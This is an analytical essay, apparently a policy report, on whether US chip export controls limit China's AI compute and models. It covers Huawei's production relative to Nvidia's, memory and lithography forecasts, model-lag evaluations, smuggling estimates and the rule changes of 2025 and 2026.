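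Huawei's output totals 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, and its average chip has about 15 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, so its total computing power is 3.8 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the edge of the study's confidence intervals, the share reaches only 6 percent.

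The Council on Foreign Relations had reached a similar result in December 2025 by a simpler method. It took the highest public estimates of Huawei's production and, to be generous, doubled them to 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei would then produce 4 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, the same figures Anthropic cited in its paper on 2028. Without the doubling, the share falls to 1 percent by 2027. Chris McGuire, who wrote the Council's analysis, had worked on export controls at the White House, so he was partly judging his own work. The two studies also share some inputs, including production estimates from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

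Both leave out other chipmakers, but including them would probably widen the gap. The Council estimates that Cambricon, another Chinese designer, might add 12 percent to Huawei's total, while Google's chips alone would add 34 percent to Nvidia's.

H100-equivalents measure a chip's rated performance, but Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice because its software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei does better at connecting chips. It plans to ship systems this year that link up to 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. This could make up for some of the weakness of each chip, but Huawei has not published measurements showing how much.

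### Why the gap in compute closes slowly

Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should run out in 2026. Losing it would reduce Huawei's compute by a larger share than its chip count, because the older 910C, which uses that memory, is more powerful than the 950 that replaces it. The 1.07 million 950s, each worth about half an H100, account for about 540,000 H100-equivalents, and the 430,000 older chips account for the other 340,000. Including the 950s that use smuggled memory, over 40 percent of Huawei's compute in 2026 depends on foreign HBM.

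Epoch AI therefore also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will process 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets about 70 percent of this HBM and that turning a wafer into a finished chip takes five months. On these assumptions, Huawei's output stays at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei makes about 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia makes nearly 100 million.

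This estimate could be too low because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. Adding them to that year's chips with Chinese HBM gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's published plans through 2029 don't include more chips of this kind, but plans can change if memory stays scarce. Smuggling could also raise Huawei's output, but even if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

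The estimate could also be too high. It assumes that only memory is in short supply, but Huawei also needs processors from SMIC. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights found that SMIC's newest process works for phone chips, but expected it to yield too few working chips of the size data centers need.

China's rapid expansion of memory production does not shrink the gap quickly, because compute depends on both how much usable HBM a company has and how much computing power it attaches to each gigabyte.

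| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute (the product of the two) | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Huawei's position in memory improves by a factor of 73 / 11 = 6.6, but its position in compute per gigabyte worsens by a factor of 9 / 2.7 = 3.3. Nvidia's better chips therefore offset most of the progress in memory, and the total gap only halves.

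The factor of 9 depends heavily on one Nvidia chip, the Rubin Ultra. Early reports put its memory at a terabyte. Because memory is scarce, Nvidia has since considered versions with as little as 192 gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes 256. Huawei could also put less memory in its chips, but it would then need more processors from SMIC. Running models often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it calculates. Measured by memory speed, in the last row of the table, Huawei's output rises from 1.4 to 3.2 percent of Nvidia's, so the controls limit running models somewhat less than training them.

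China supplied 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If Chinese companies would buy a fifth of Nvidia's output today, B is 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and about 20 million in 2028. Leverage is then 84 percent in 2026, counting all of Huawei's chips, and 95 percent in 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese HBM. Much of that rise occurs because the 2028 figure leaves out foreign and slower memory. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM in both years, leverage falls from 97 to 95 percent. These figures ignore American chips that China still buys or smuggles, which lower actual leverage. But they suggest that Chinese production will not weaken the controls much before 2029.

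China's own chipmaking could start to wear the controls down in 2030. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China's output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) wafers grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Leverage would then be between 53 and 63 percent if Nvidia's output had not grown since 2028, and about 70 to 77 percent if it had doubled. Epoch AI calls this calculation much rougher than its others, partly because Huawei has not published specifications for the chip used in the calculation.

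### Stacking chips to get around lithography

Huawei's best chip in 2026 has half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The chip it plans for late 2028 should come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to lag by three to four years until at least 2030. Somala and Bye estimate a lag of around four years, taking into account that Huawei brought its plans forward in September 2026 and now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, partly by using less precise arithmetic.

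Even if Chinese chips stay the same number of years behind U.S. chips, the ratio between their performance can grow. Nvidia's best chip is about 7 times as powerful as Huawei's best in 2026, and on paper it will be about 17.5 times as powerful in 2027.

The underlying problem is how many transistors SMIC can fit on a chip. Its newest process prints 113 million per square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's current generation prints about 224 million. Huawei can make up for this with larger pieces of silicon, called dies, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of dies that work is

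yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Suppose 70 percent of dies work at 137 square millimeters, the size of a Huawei phone chip. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent work at 800 square millimeters, which is close to the largest size a fab can print. This is probably why Huawei cut its AI dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters. At the defect rate of this example, the change would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent.

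Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits on top of each other. This fits more transistors above each square millimeter without shrinking them, and shortens the distance signals travel. Huawei is trying the method on phones first, and reports that its first folded phone chip, in 2026, has 54 percent more transistors for its area than its predecessor. Folded AI chips are due in 2030. By 2031, Huawei wants to match the density of a 1.4-nanometer process, which is roughly what TSMC plans to have in production by 2029.

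Big AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. A two-layer stack works only if both dies work. At the yields above, half of the stacks made from phone dies would work, but only 1 or 2 percent of those made from 800-square-millimeter dies. Huawei could avoid some of this waste by testing dies before joining them. It would still have to cool a stack that uses hundreds of watts, compared with about 10 for a phone chip.

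LogicFolding, which joins layers of a chip together, is the largest uncertainty about Chinese chips after 2030, because it could make them much better without better lithography. American and allied controls don't cover most of the machines that join the layers. China's packaging companies have decades of experience, and one of its memory makers already uses the same kind of bonding. The Dutch company Besi, which leads the market for one type of bonding machine, made about 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. The existing controls would hinder Huawei more later, because they cover some of the tools it would need for three or more layers.

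Nvidia can stack chips too, and reportedly plans to do so in 2028, two years before Huawei, using TSMC's denser layers. So LogicFolding may help Huawei keep its lag from growing, but it doesn't give Huawei an advantage over Nvidia.

### When China could make its own machines

China's SMIC makes Huawei's chips on DUV machines from ASML, whose engineers still maintain them. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told Congress that China probably could not keep the machines running without this help. He estimated that a factory with only Chinese equipment could make roughly 90-nanometer chips, which companies first sold in 2004. If China could make its own machines, the United States and its allies could no longer limit how many chips it made.

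*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimates when Chinese fabs might reach two milestones. The first is making 7-nanometer chips on a large commercial scale with Chinese immersion DUV machines, which focus light through a layer of water to make finer patterns. The second is making 5-nanometer chips on that scale with Chinese EUV machines.

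The forecast assumes that China will take about as long as the rest of the world did, and applies this in two ways. One method starts from the year China's industry began work and adds the time the global industry needed. The other starts from the old ASML machine most like China's latest prototype and adds the time ASML needed from that point.

| Milestone | From the start of the industry | From the latest prototype |
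|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometer chips with Chinese DUV machines | 2002 + 30 = 2032, to 2011 + 27 = 2038 | 2025 + 8 = 2033, to 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| 5-nanometer chips with Chinese EUV machines | 2015 + 23 = 2038, to 2021 + 23 = 2044 | 2025 + 12 = 2037, to 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

The forecast uses the middle of each range as its median, about 2035 for DUV and between 2038 and 2041 for EUV. The ranges show how the estimate changes with the choice of starting and finishing dates, so the true date could easily fall outside them. They are not confidence intervals, and the forecast doesn't give probabilities.

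The estimate's obvious weakness is that it rests on one example, ASML, which was a pioneer. ASML tried making EUV light from xenon before it settled on tin, but China already knows that tin works and can skip that step. China can also hire former ASML employees, steal designs, take old machines apart and spend far more money. The latest phase of its national chip fund has $48 billion to invest. But ASML could rely on the world's best makers of lenses and lasers, and it tested its machines with TSMC, Intel and Samsung. Chinese suppliers and fabs have less experience. Chinese companies have less than 1 percent of the market even for DUV types of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer.

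Powerful AI could also speed up the work through better simulations and automated laboratories. The date by which China can supply itself therefore depends partly on when AGI arrives. If AGI arrives in 2030 and China has access to something similar, ASML's history is a poor guide to the years afterwards. The forecast is most useful if AGI comes late.

Slashdot's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* dates the forecast to June 2026. The next month, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that a little-known state company, Aishengna, had started making immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. The new Chinese machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's.

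This is slightly ahead of the forecast's schedule, but it is not the forecast's milestone, which is using such a machine to produce 7-nanometer chips in bulk. That is harder than making the machine. The forecast assumed that China would have a machine like ASML's 2009 model in 2027, and ASML needed another six to nine years to get from that model to the milestone. If the new machines are as good as the 2009 model, the forecast range becomes only one year earlier, between 2032 and 2035.

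China's DUV machines also rely on foreign parts. Slashdot notes that some critical parts come from Japan. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the main Chinese DUV machine uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells such lenses only to ASML. According to the same report, however, Huawei now coordinates the whole Chinese effort, pays suppliers and gets fabs to try their machines. The AI Futures Project considers use in real factories the most important sign of progress.

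Estimates for EUV seem to disagree by more than fifteen years, but they mostly describe different events.

| Who made the estimate | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, for its secret prototype | First working chips | 2028 |
| Reuters' sources on the same project | First working chips | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex, a Chinese startup, October 2026 | Commercial EUV light source | 2029 to 2031 |
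| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Pre-commercial EUV machines | By 2030 |
| ASML's chief executive, 2024 | China reaches the level of ASML's most advanced machines | 2034 to 2039 |
| Experts in the Korea Herald, October 2026 | Viable EUV machine | Not before about 2036 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 5-nanometer chips on a large commercial scale | 2037 to 2044 |

Reuters revealed the prototype in December 2025. Its builders used parts from old ASML machines. It can produce EUV light but has not made a chip. Tom's Hardware gives both dates for its first chips. ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019, so even if Dylan Patel's forecast for 2030 is right, large-scale production might not come until around 2040.

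Langdao Silex says that 90 percent of the components in its light source are Chinese. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that the light source falls far short of what commercial production needs. One expert Jo interviewed suspects that China publicizes such prototypes partly to persuade the United States that the controls are pointless. Once China's EUV machines work, however, it would not need huge numbers of them to make a difference. StationLM quotes Dylan Patel's estimate that three and a half EUV machines are enough to supply a gigawatt of AI computing.

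### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

The leverage formula assumes that the controls don't change M. If the controls cause China to make more chips than it otherwise would, they are worth less than the formula implies.

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls have sped up China's effort to replace foreign chip technology with its own. Chinese companies supplied 10 to 15 percent of the chipmaking equipment sold in China before the controls tightened, 25 percent in 2024, and 35 percent in 2025. The government had spent an estimated $150 billion on the chip industry since 2014, but Chinese customers still preferred foreign products because they were better. After the controls, buying from abroad meant risking a sudden loss of supply, so customers began to want the Chinese products the government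 had long been pressing them to buy.

Gregory Allen made the opposite case two years earlier in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. He accepts that the controls made China want self-supply more, but argues that this does not mean China will achieve it sooner. The 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025 already called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the major controls. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew extremely fast both before and after the controls, though slightly more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar-cell manufacturing equipment, which the United States never restricted.

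One of Allen's own examples counts against this argument. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working to remove American technology from YMTC's production. No important controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it was reacting to what the United States had done to ZTE, another Chinese company, in 2018. So earlier American controls were part of the reason the drive for self-sufficiency grew before 2022.

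Allen's figures also end before the market share of Chinese toolmakers jumped in 2025, but that jump is weaker evidence of their progress than it appears. Chinese fabs had bought far more foreign equipment than they needed because they expected stricter rules, and foreign suppliers were already predicting a drop in orders in 2024. When foreign sales fall, the Chinese share rises even if Chinese toolmakers sell no more than before. For example, if their sales stayed at $10 billion while the total market fell from $40 billion to $29 billion, their share would rise from 25 to about 35 percent. CSIS thinks the gains probably came from equipment for older kinds of chips.

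An earlier CSET study lists five things that help Chinese toolmakers catch up: foreign components, subsidies, designs they can copy, experienced engineers, and fabs willing to test their machines. The controls make components, foreign machines and expert help harder to get. They encourage subsidies, but CSET thought China was already offering more money than the industry could use efficiently. The controls help China most clearly by making fabs more willing to test Chinese machines. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times*, in a remark quoted by the AI Futures Project, that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine", but two years later SMIC was testing one.

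Chip bans may help Huawei improve its software in a similar way. Epoch AI points out that Chinese AI companies that have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix. A chip ban gives Huawei these customers without depriving Chinese fabs of chipmaking machines, so it is more likely than equipment controls to speed up China's shift to making its own chips.

So far, the controls have probably sped up China's replacement of ordinary foreign equipment with its own and slowed its production of advanced AI chips. American Affairs argues that the strategy of blocking China at a few choke points has failed, and cites the goal of Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, to reach about 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028. But China also aimed to make 70 percent of its chips by 2025 and made only about 30 percent. An output of 4 percent of Nvidia's also doesn't look like failure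 for a policy meant to limit AI compute. It is still unclear whether the controls will lead China to develop its own lithography machines sooner, because no one knows how hard SMIC would have tried to use Chinese machines if it could have kept buying ASML's best ones.

### Chinese chips if AGI arrives in 2028, 2035 or 2045

If AGI arrives in 2028, China will still depend heavily on foreign chips. Huawei would make at most a few percent of Nvidia's output unless smuggling increased enormously, and neither LogicFolding nor Chinese lithography would have had time to change that. Epoch AI has no full model for years after 2028.

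The estimates allow very different outcomes for 2035. If Chinese companies would otherwise buy a fifth of Nvidia's output, leverage falls to half once Chinese factories make that much themselves. Epoch AI estimates that, with Chinese memory only, they will make 1 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028, so their output relative to Nvidia's would have to grow 20-fold. If the gap kept halving every two years, as it does between 2026 and 2028, they would reach a fifth in about 2037. That trend rests on only two points, both of them forecasts. The date would be earlier if LogicFolding yielded working AI chips, or later if SMIC's yields were poor. Chinese DUV machines may be making 7-nanometer chips in bulk by 2035, but the lithography forecast does not show Chinese EUV machines doing the same by then. Wildeford and Manheim's guess that China could begin to close the gap around 2035 is reasonable,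 but so is Grunewald's view that the controls could still matter.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate of chip production for 2045. The lithography forecast runs to 2044, but it covers only machines, not the number or quality of the chips they make. If it is roughly right, by 2045 China will be using its own EUV machines to print 5-nanometer chips, which TSMC started making in 2020, and the United States will no longer be able to limit how many China makes. If chips have kept improving, Chinese companies may still want Nvidia's newest ones, and refusing to sell them could still slow China down, but if chips have stopped improving, the United States will have few better chips to withhold.

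## What the controls have done to Chinese AI so far

Defending a policy that has already worked doesn't require a forecast of AGI. In July 2025, after almost three years of chip controls, Chris Miller concluded in AI Frontiers that they had greatly limited how many advanced chips China makes and how much of the world's AI infrastructure (the chips and servers in data centers) it supplies, but had hardly affected the quality of its AI models.

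### Chips and data centers

Miller thinks that if China could have bought any chipmaking machine it wanted, SMIC would probably have bought many EUV machines and could have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. With the controls in place, the US commerce secretary expected Huawei to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while China had legally imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips the year before. Huawei also got over 2 million chips from TSMC through a shell company, far more than Chinese factories made for it.

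Huawei's output has since grown to about 1.5 million chips a year, but together those chips have only about 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Chinese chips made up over half of sales in China by July 2026, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). That share would also rise if Nvidia sold less there, so it is weak evidence that Chinese companies have enough chips.

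Miller found only one announced deal to sell Chinese AI chips outside China. Huawei was to supply 3,000 chips to Malaysia, but the Malaysian government retracted the announcement. Chips from American firms still made up 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

Miller's test leaves out one way China can gain influence abroad. Foreign companies can download Chinese models and run them on Nvidia's chips. According to The Cipher Brief, Mike Kuiken, of a commission that advises Congress on China, said that 17 of the top 20 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, are Chinese.

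### How many months behind

A Chinese model's lag is usually the time since an American model first reached the same level. To compare levels, evaluators combine many tests into one score. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does this with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

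p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times V4's odds. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

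In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 matched models only two months older. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI picked its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public.

Other evaluators have looked at newer models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests only hacking skills. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model up to then. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, estimates Kimi K3's place on Epoch AI's index, and Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* gives a personal judgment of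 the model.

| Chinese model | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models from 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Index of many tests | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | CAISI | Tests in five fields | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Overall ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | Epoch's index, preliminary | 4 to 5 months |
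| Kimi K3, July 2026 | *On Kimi K3* | One writer's judgment | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

The lag seems to have shrunk up to the summer of 2026. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after Kimi K3 came out, went further and said the lead was gone. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one popular index in July but had fallen to ninth by September because American companies had released better models. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

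How Kimi K3 compares with American models depends on the task. It took first place in a test of building web pages. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, it scored about 39 percent, while some American models scored close to 90, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5.

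The gap looks much smaller in percent than in months. Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the top models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence had it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Percentage gaps look small partly because many tests have become too easy to separate good models. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 was three points behind GPT-5.5 on a mathematics contest where GPT-5.5 got everything right, but 34 points behind on an unpublished programming test. For the same reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) against using one set of tests to follow the gap over several years.

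Measuring the gap in months can also be misleading if the leader speeds up. Suppose China is six months behind when American progress doubles in speed, while Chinese progress continues at the same pace. Six months later, China is still six months behind, but it needs another 12 months to match the newest American models. Something like this may be happening. scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3 was only four to five months behind, but that Chinese models would take nine to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

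### Shortages, and models built on Chinese chips

Chinese executives have complained about the controls for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested in 2025 that shortages could slow the adoption of AI by making it scarcer or more expensive to run. After releasing R1, DeepSeek had to restrict access for software developers, and Miller presumes that it lacked the chips to serve them all.

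The same article cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been sitting unused, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage. State-owned firms had built many of the data centers and ran them badly, so China could have idle chips while its best laboratories couldn't get enough good ones. Miller suggests that the controls may have made this worse by convincing officials that AI chips were so important that state firms should buy them regardless of need, but he calls the evidence weak.

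Chinese companies used to train nearly all their AI models on foreign chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90 percent were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips came out in January 2024.

The largest known example since then is LongCat 2.0, from the delivery company Meituan. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. LongCat uses about 48 billion of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token, or piece of text, and it learned from 35 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that takes

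6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 operations,

which the cluster could have done in about 33 days. Cunningham finds Meituan's account believable, though Meituan has not published how long training took or how efficiently the chips worked. LongCat performs about as well as the smaller, cheaper American models.

Chinese chips are better suited to running models than to training them. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of three to five Huawei chips when running models and eight to ten when training a leading model. In a talk to investors that leaked in July 2026, Liang said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham thinks those chips could handle all of DeepSeek's current traffic and much of the later stages of training. But DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

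This suggests that the chip controls slow Chinese AI more than they block it. A training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips, compared with about five days on as many GB300s. The final run takes perhaps a fifth of the computing needed to develop a new model, because developers first have to test many ideas. A company with slow chips can still finish a model, but it can test fewer ideas while developing it.

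### Chips that got through

Many of the Nvidia chips in China are there despite the export controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that the country has obtained enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeated that figure on December 4. An H100 uses 700 watts, and perhaps twice that with its share of the servers and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100s. If the chips are all B200s, which are faster and more efficient, their computing power equals that of about 1.7 million H100s. Either figure is more than Huawei's production for 2026, which is equivalent to 880,000 H100s.

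Smuggling on this scale would weaken the controls considerably. If Chinese companies would have bought a fifth of Nvidia's output without the controls, then counting only Huawei's production, the controls removed 84 percent of the compute China could have gained in 2026. If all the smuggled chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate also arrived that year, the controls removed only 53 to 64 percent. The chips probably arrived over a longer period, so the share removed in 2026 should be higher than that.

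SemiAnalysis relies partly on private sources, which outsiders can't check. Its public evidence is trade data, in which China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Some of the difference is innocent, because China counts anything made in Taiwan, even if it came through another country, and the data include ordinary servers that anyone may sell. But the average prices are so high that many of the machines must contain AI chips. SemiAnalysis puts the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, not counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Amodei argued in January 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide even $10 billion. SemiAnalysis's estimate is slightly above $10 billion, though the trade left traces in public statistics.

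Estimates of chip smuggling have grown greatly. Blablová and Rahman thought in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought in tens of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate on December 3, 2026 that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had followed the rules. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. The testimony makes it harder to deny that smuggling happens, but it doesn't confirm SemiAnalysis's number.

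### What would have happened without the controls

The lag between Chinese models and the frontier doesn't show how much the controls have slowed China. If Chinese models are five months behind, they may have been five months behind anyway, in which case the controls have achieved nothing. But China might instead have been three months ahead with all the chips it wanted, which would mean the controls have set it back by eight months. Critics and supporters of the controls can therefore both cite the same lag.

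Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, its best model of 2025, with about a sixteenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If better methods cut the compute needed fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute should be two years behind if neither side's compute grows, and one year behind if both sides also quadruple their compute every year. Kimi K2 Thinking was only about seven months behind on Epoch's index.

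Chinese engineers may have made up for the missing chips by finding more efficient methods, in which case more chips might have put them level with the Americans or ahead. They may also have copied American models through distillation. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts saw other explanations too. If copying made up for most of the shortfall, the Chinese companies would stay a little behind however many chips they had, because they can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. Compute may also matter less than Amodei's figure implies, which would make the controls less effective.

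The smuggling is evidence that chips matter, because companies would not spend billions of dollars on illegal chips, and risk losing them, if they could do as well without them. But they may want the chips more for serving customers than for catching up with American models.

Better evidence could come from several places:

- **Distillation.** If American companies manage to stop it and the lag grows, copying was hiding some of the effect of the chip shortage.
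- **Differences within China.** If Chinese companies with many Nvidia chips consistently build better models than equally skilled ones without them, the controls are probably holding the others back.
- **Changes in the rules.** Washington allowed more sales from December 2025 and tightened the rules again in November 2026. If compute matters, the extra chips should help Chinese models about one to two and a half years after the sales, and the tighter rules should hurt them after a similar delay.

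The last comparison will be hard to interpret if the pace of American progress changes at the same time, and most of its results won't be available until 2027 or later. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 has to choose a policy before seeing them, while someone who expects it in 2045 has time to learn whether the controls work first.

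## Denying chips or selling them, from the policy reversals of 2025 and 2026

The rule changes since 2025 will hardly affect Chinese AI models before 2027, but chip sales respond within months. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington stopped the sale of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed it again, approved a much more powerful one, and then restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. These reversals test the strategies of denying China compute and of selling it American chips so that it keeps needing them. The test is rough because Beijing was changing its own import rules at the same time.

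### The reversals in order

| Date | What changed | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington requires a license for Nvidia's H20 | Sales stop |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Little direct effect, since the quotas were for other countries |
| July 2025 | Washington lets H20 sales resume | Chinese companies may buy again |
| Later in 2025 | Beijing tells companies not to buy H20s, then bans purchases of Nvidia chips | China limits its own imports |
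| December 8, 2025 | The Trump administration announces sales of the H200 | A far better chip becomes available |
| January 15, 2026 | The H200 rule takes effect | BIS judges each application, up to a volume cap |
| By October 2026 | Chinese companies need Beijing's approval to import permitted Nvidia chips | China rations its own imports |
| November 19, 2026 | A new rule covers overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies | Renting many chips abroad requires a license |

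Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the Biden-era limits. It is weak at training models but good at running them. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), Jensen Huang personally persuaded Trump to drop the ban, arguing that the United States is better off if China depends on American chips than if it has none. This was a new position for the industry. When the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company suggested selling China the best American AI hardware.

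The Diffusion Rule was mostly about other countries, so its repeal doesn't test either strategy very well. In April 2025, the chip industry's association objected that the rule put quotas on mainstream computing products regardless of how buyers used them (SIA, 2025). BIS dropped the rule the next month but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts still applied (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

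The H200 rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number American customers have received. The government also put a 25 percent tariff on these H200s, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

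Chinese companies could still rent American chips that they could not buy, and the November rule is meant to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to knowingly ship advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the center will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Those already supplying such companies have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on, but it exempts American companies operating in those countries.

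"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. About 760 H200s reach that threshold, and at 40 percent of their rated speed they would need about a year to perform the 10^25 operations used to train Meituan's LongCat 2.0. The threshold is so low that it covers almost any serious training run, though BIS will consider applications case by case and has exempted systems that recommend products and posts to users.

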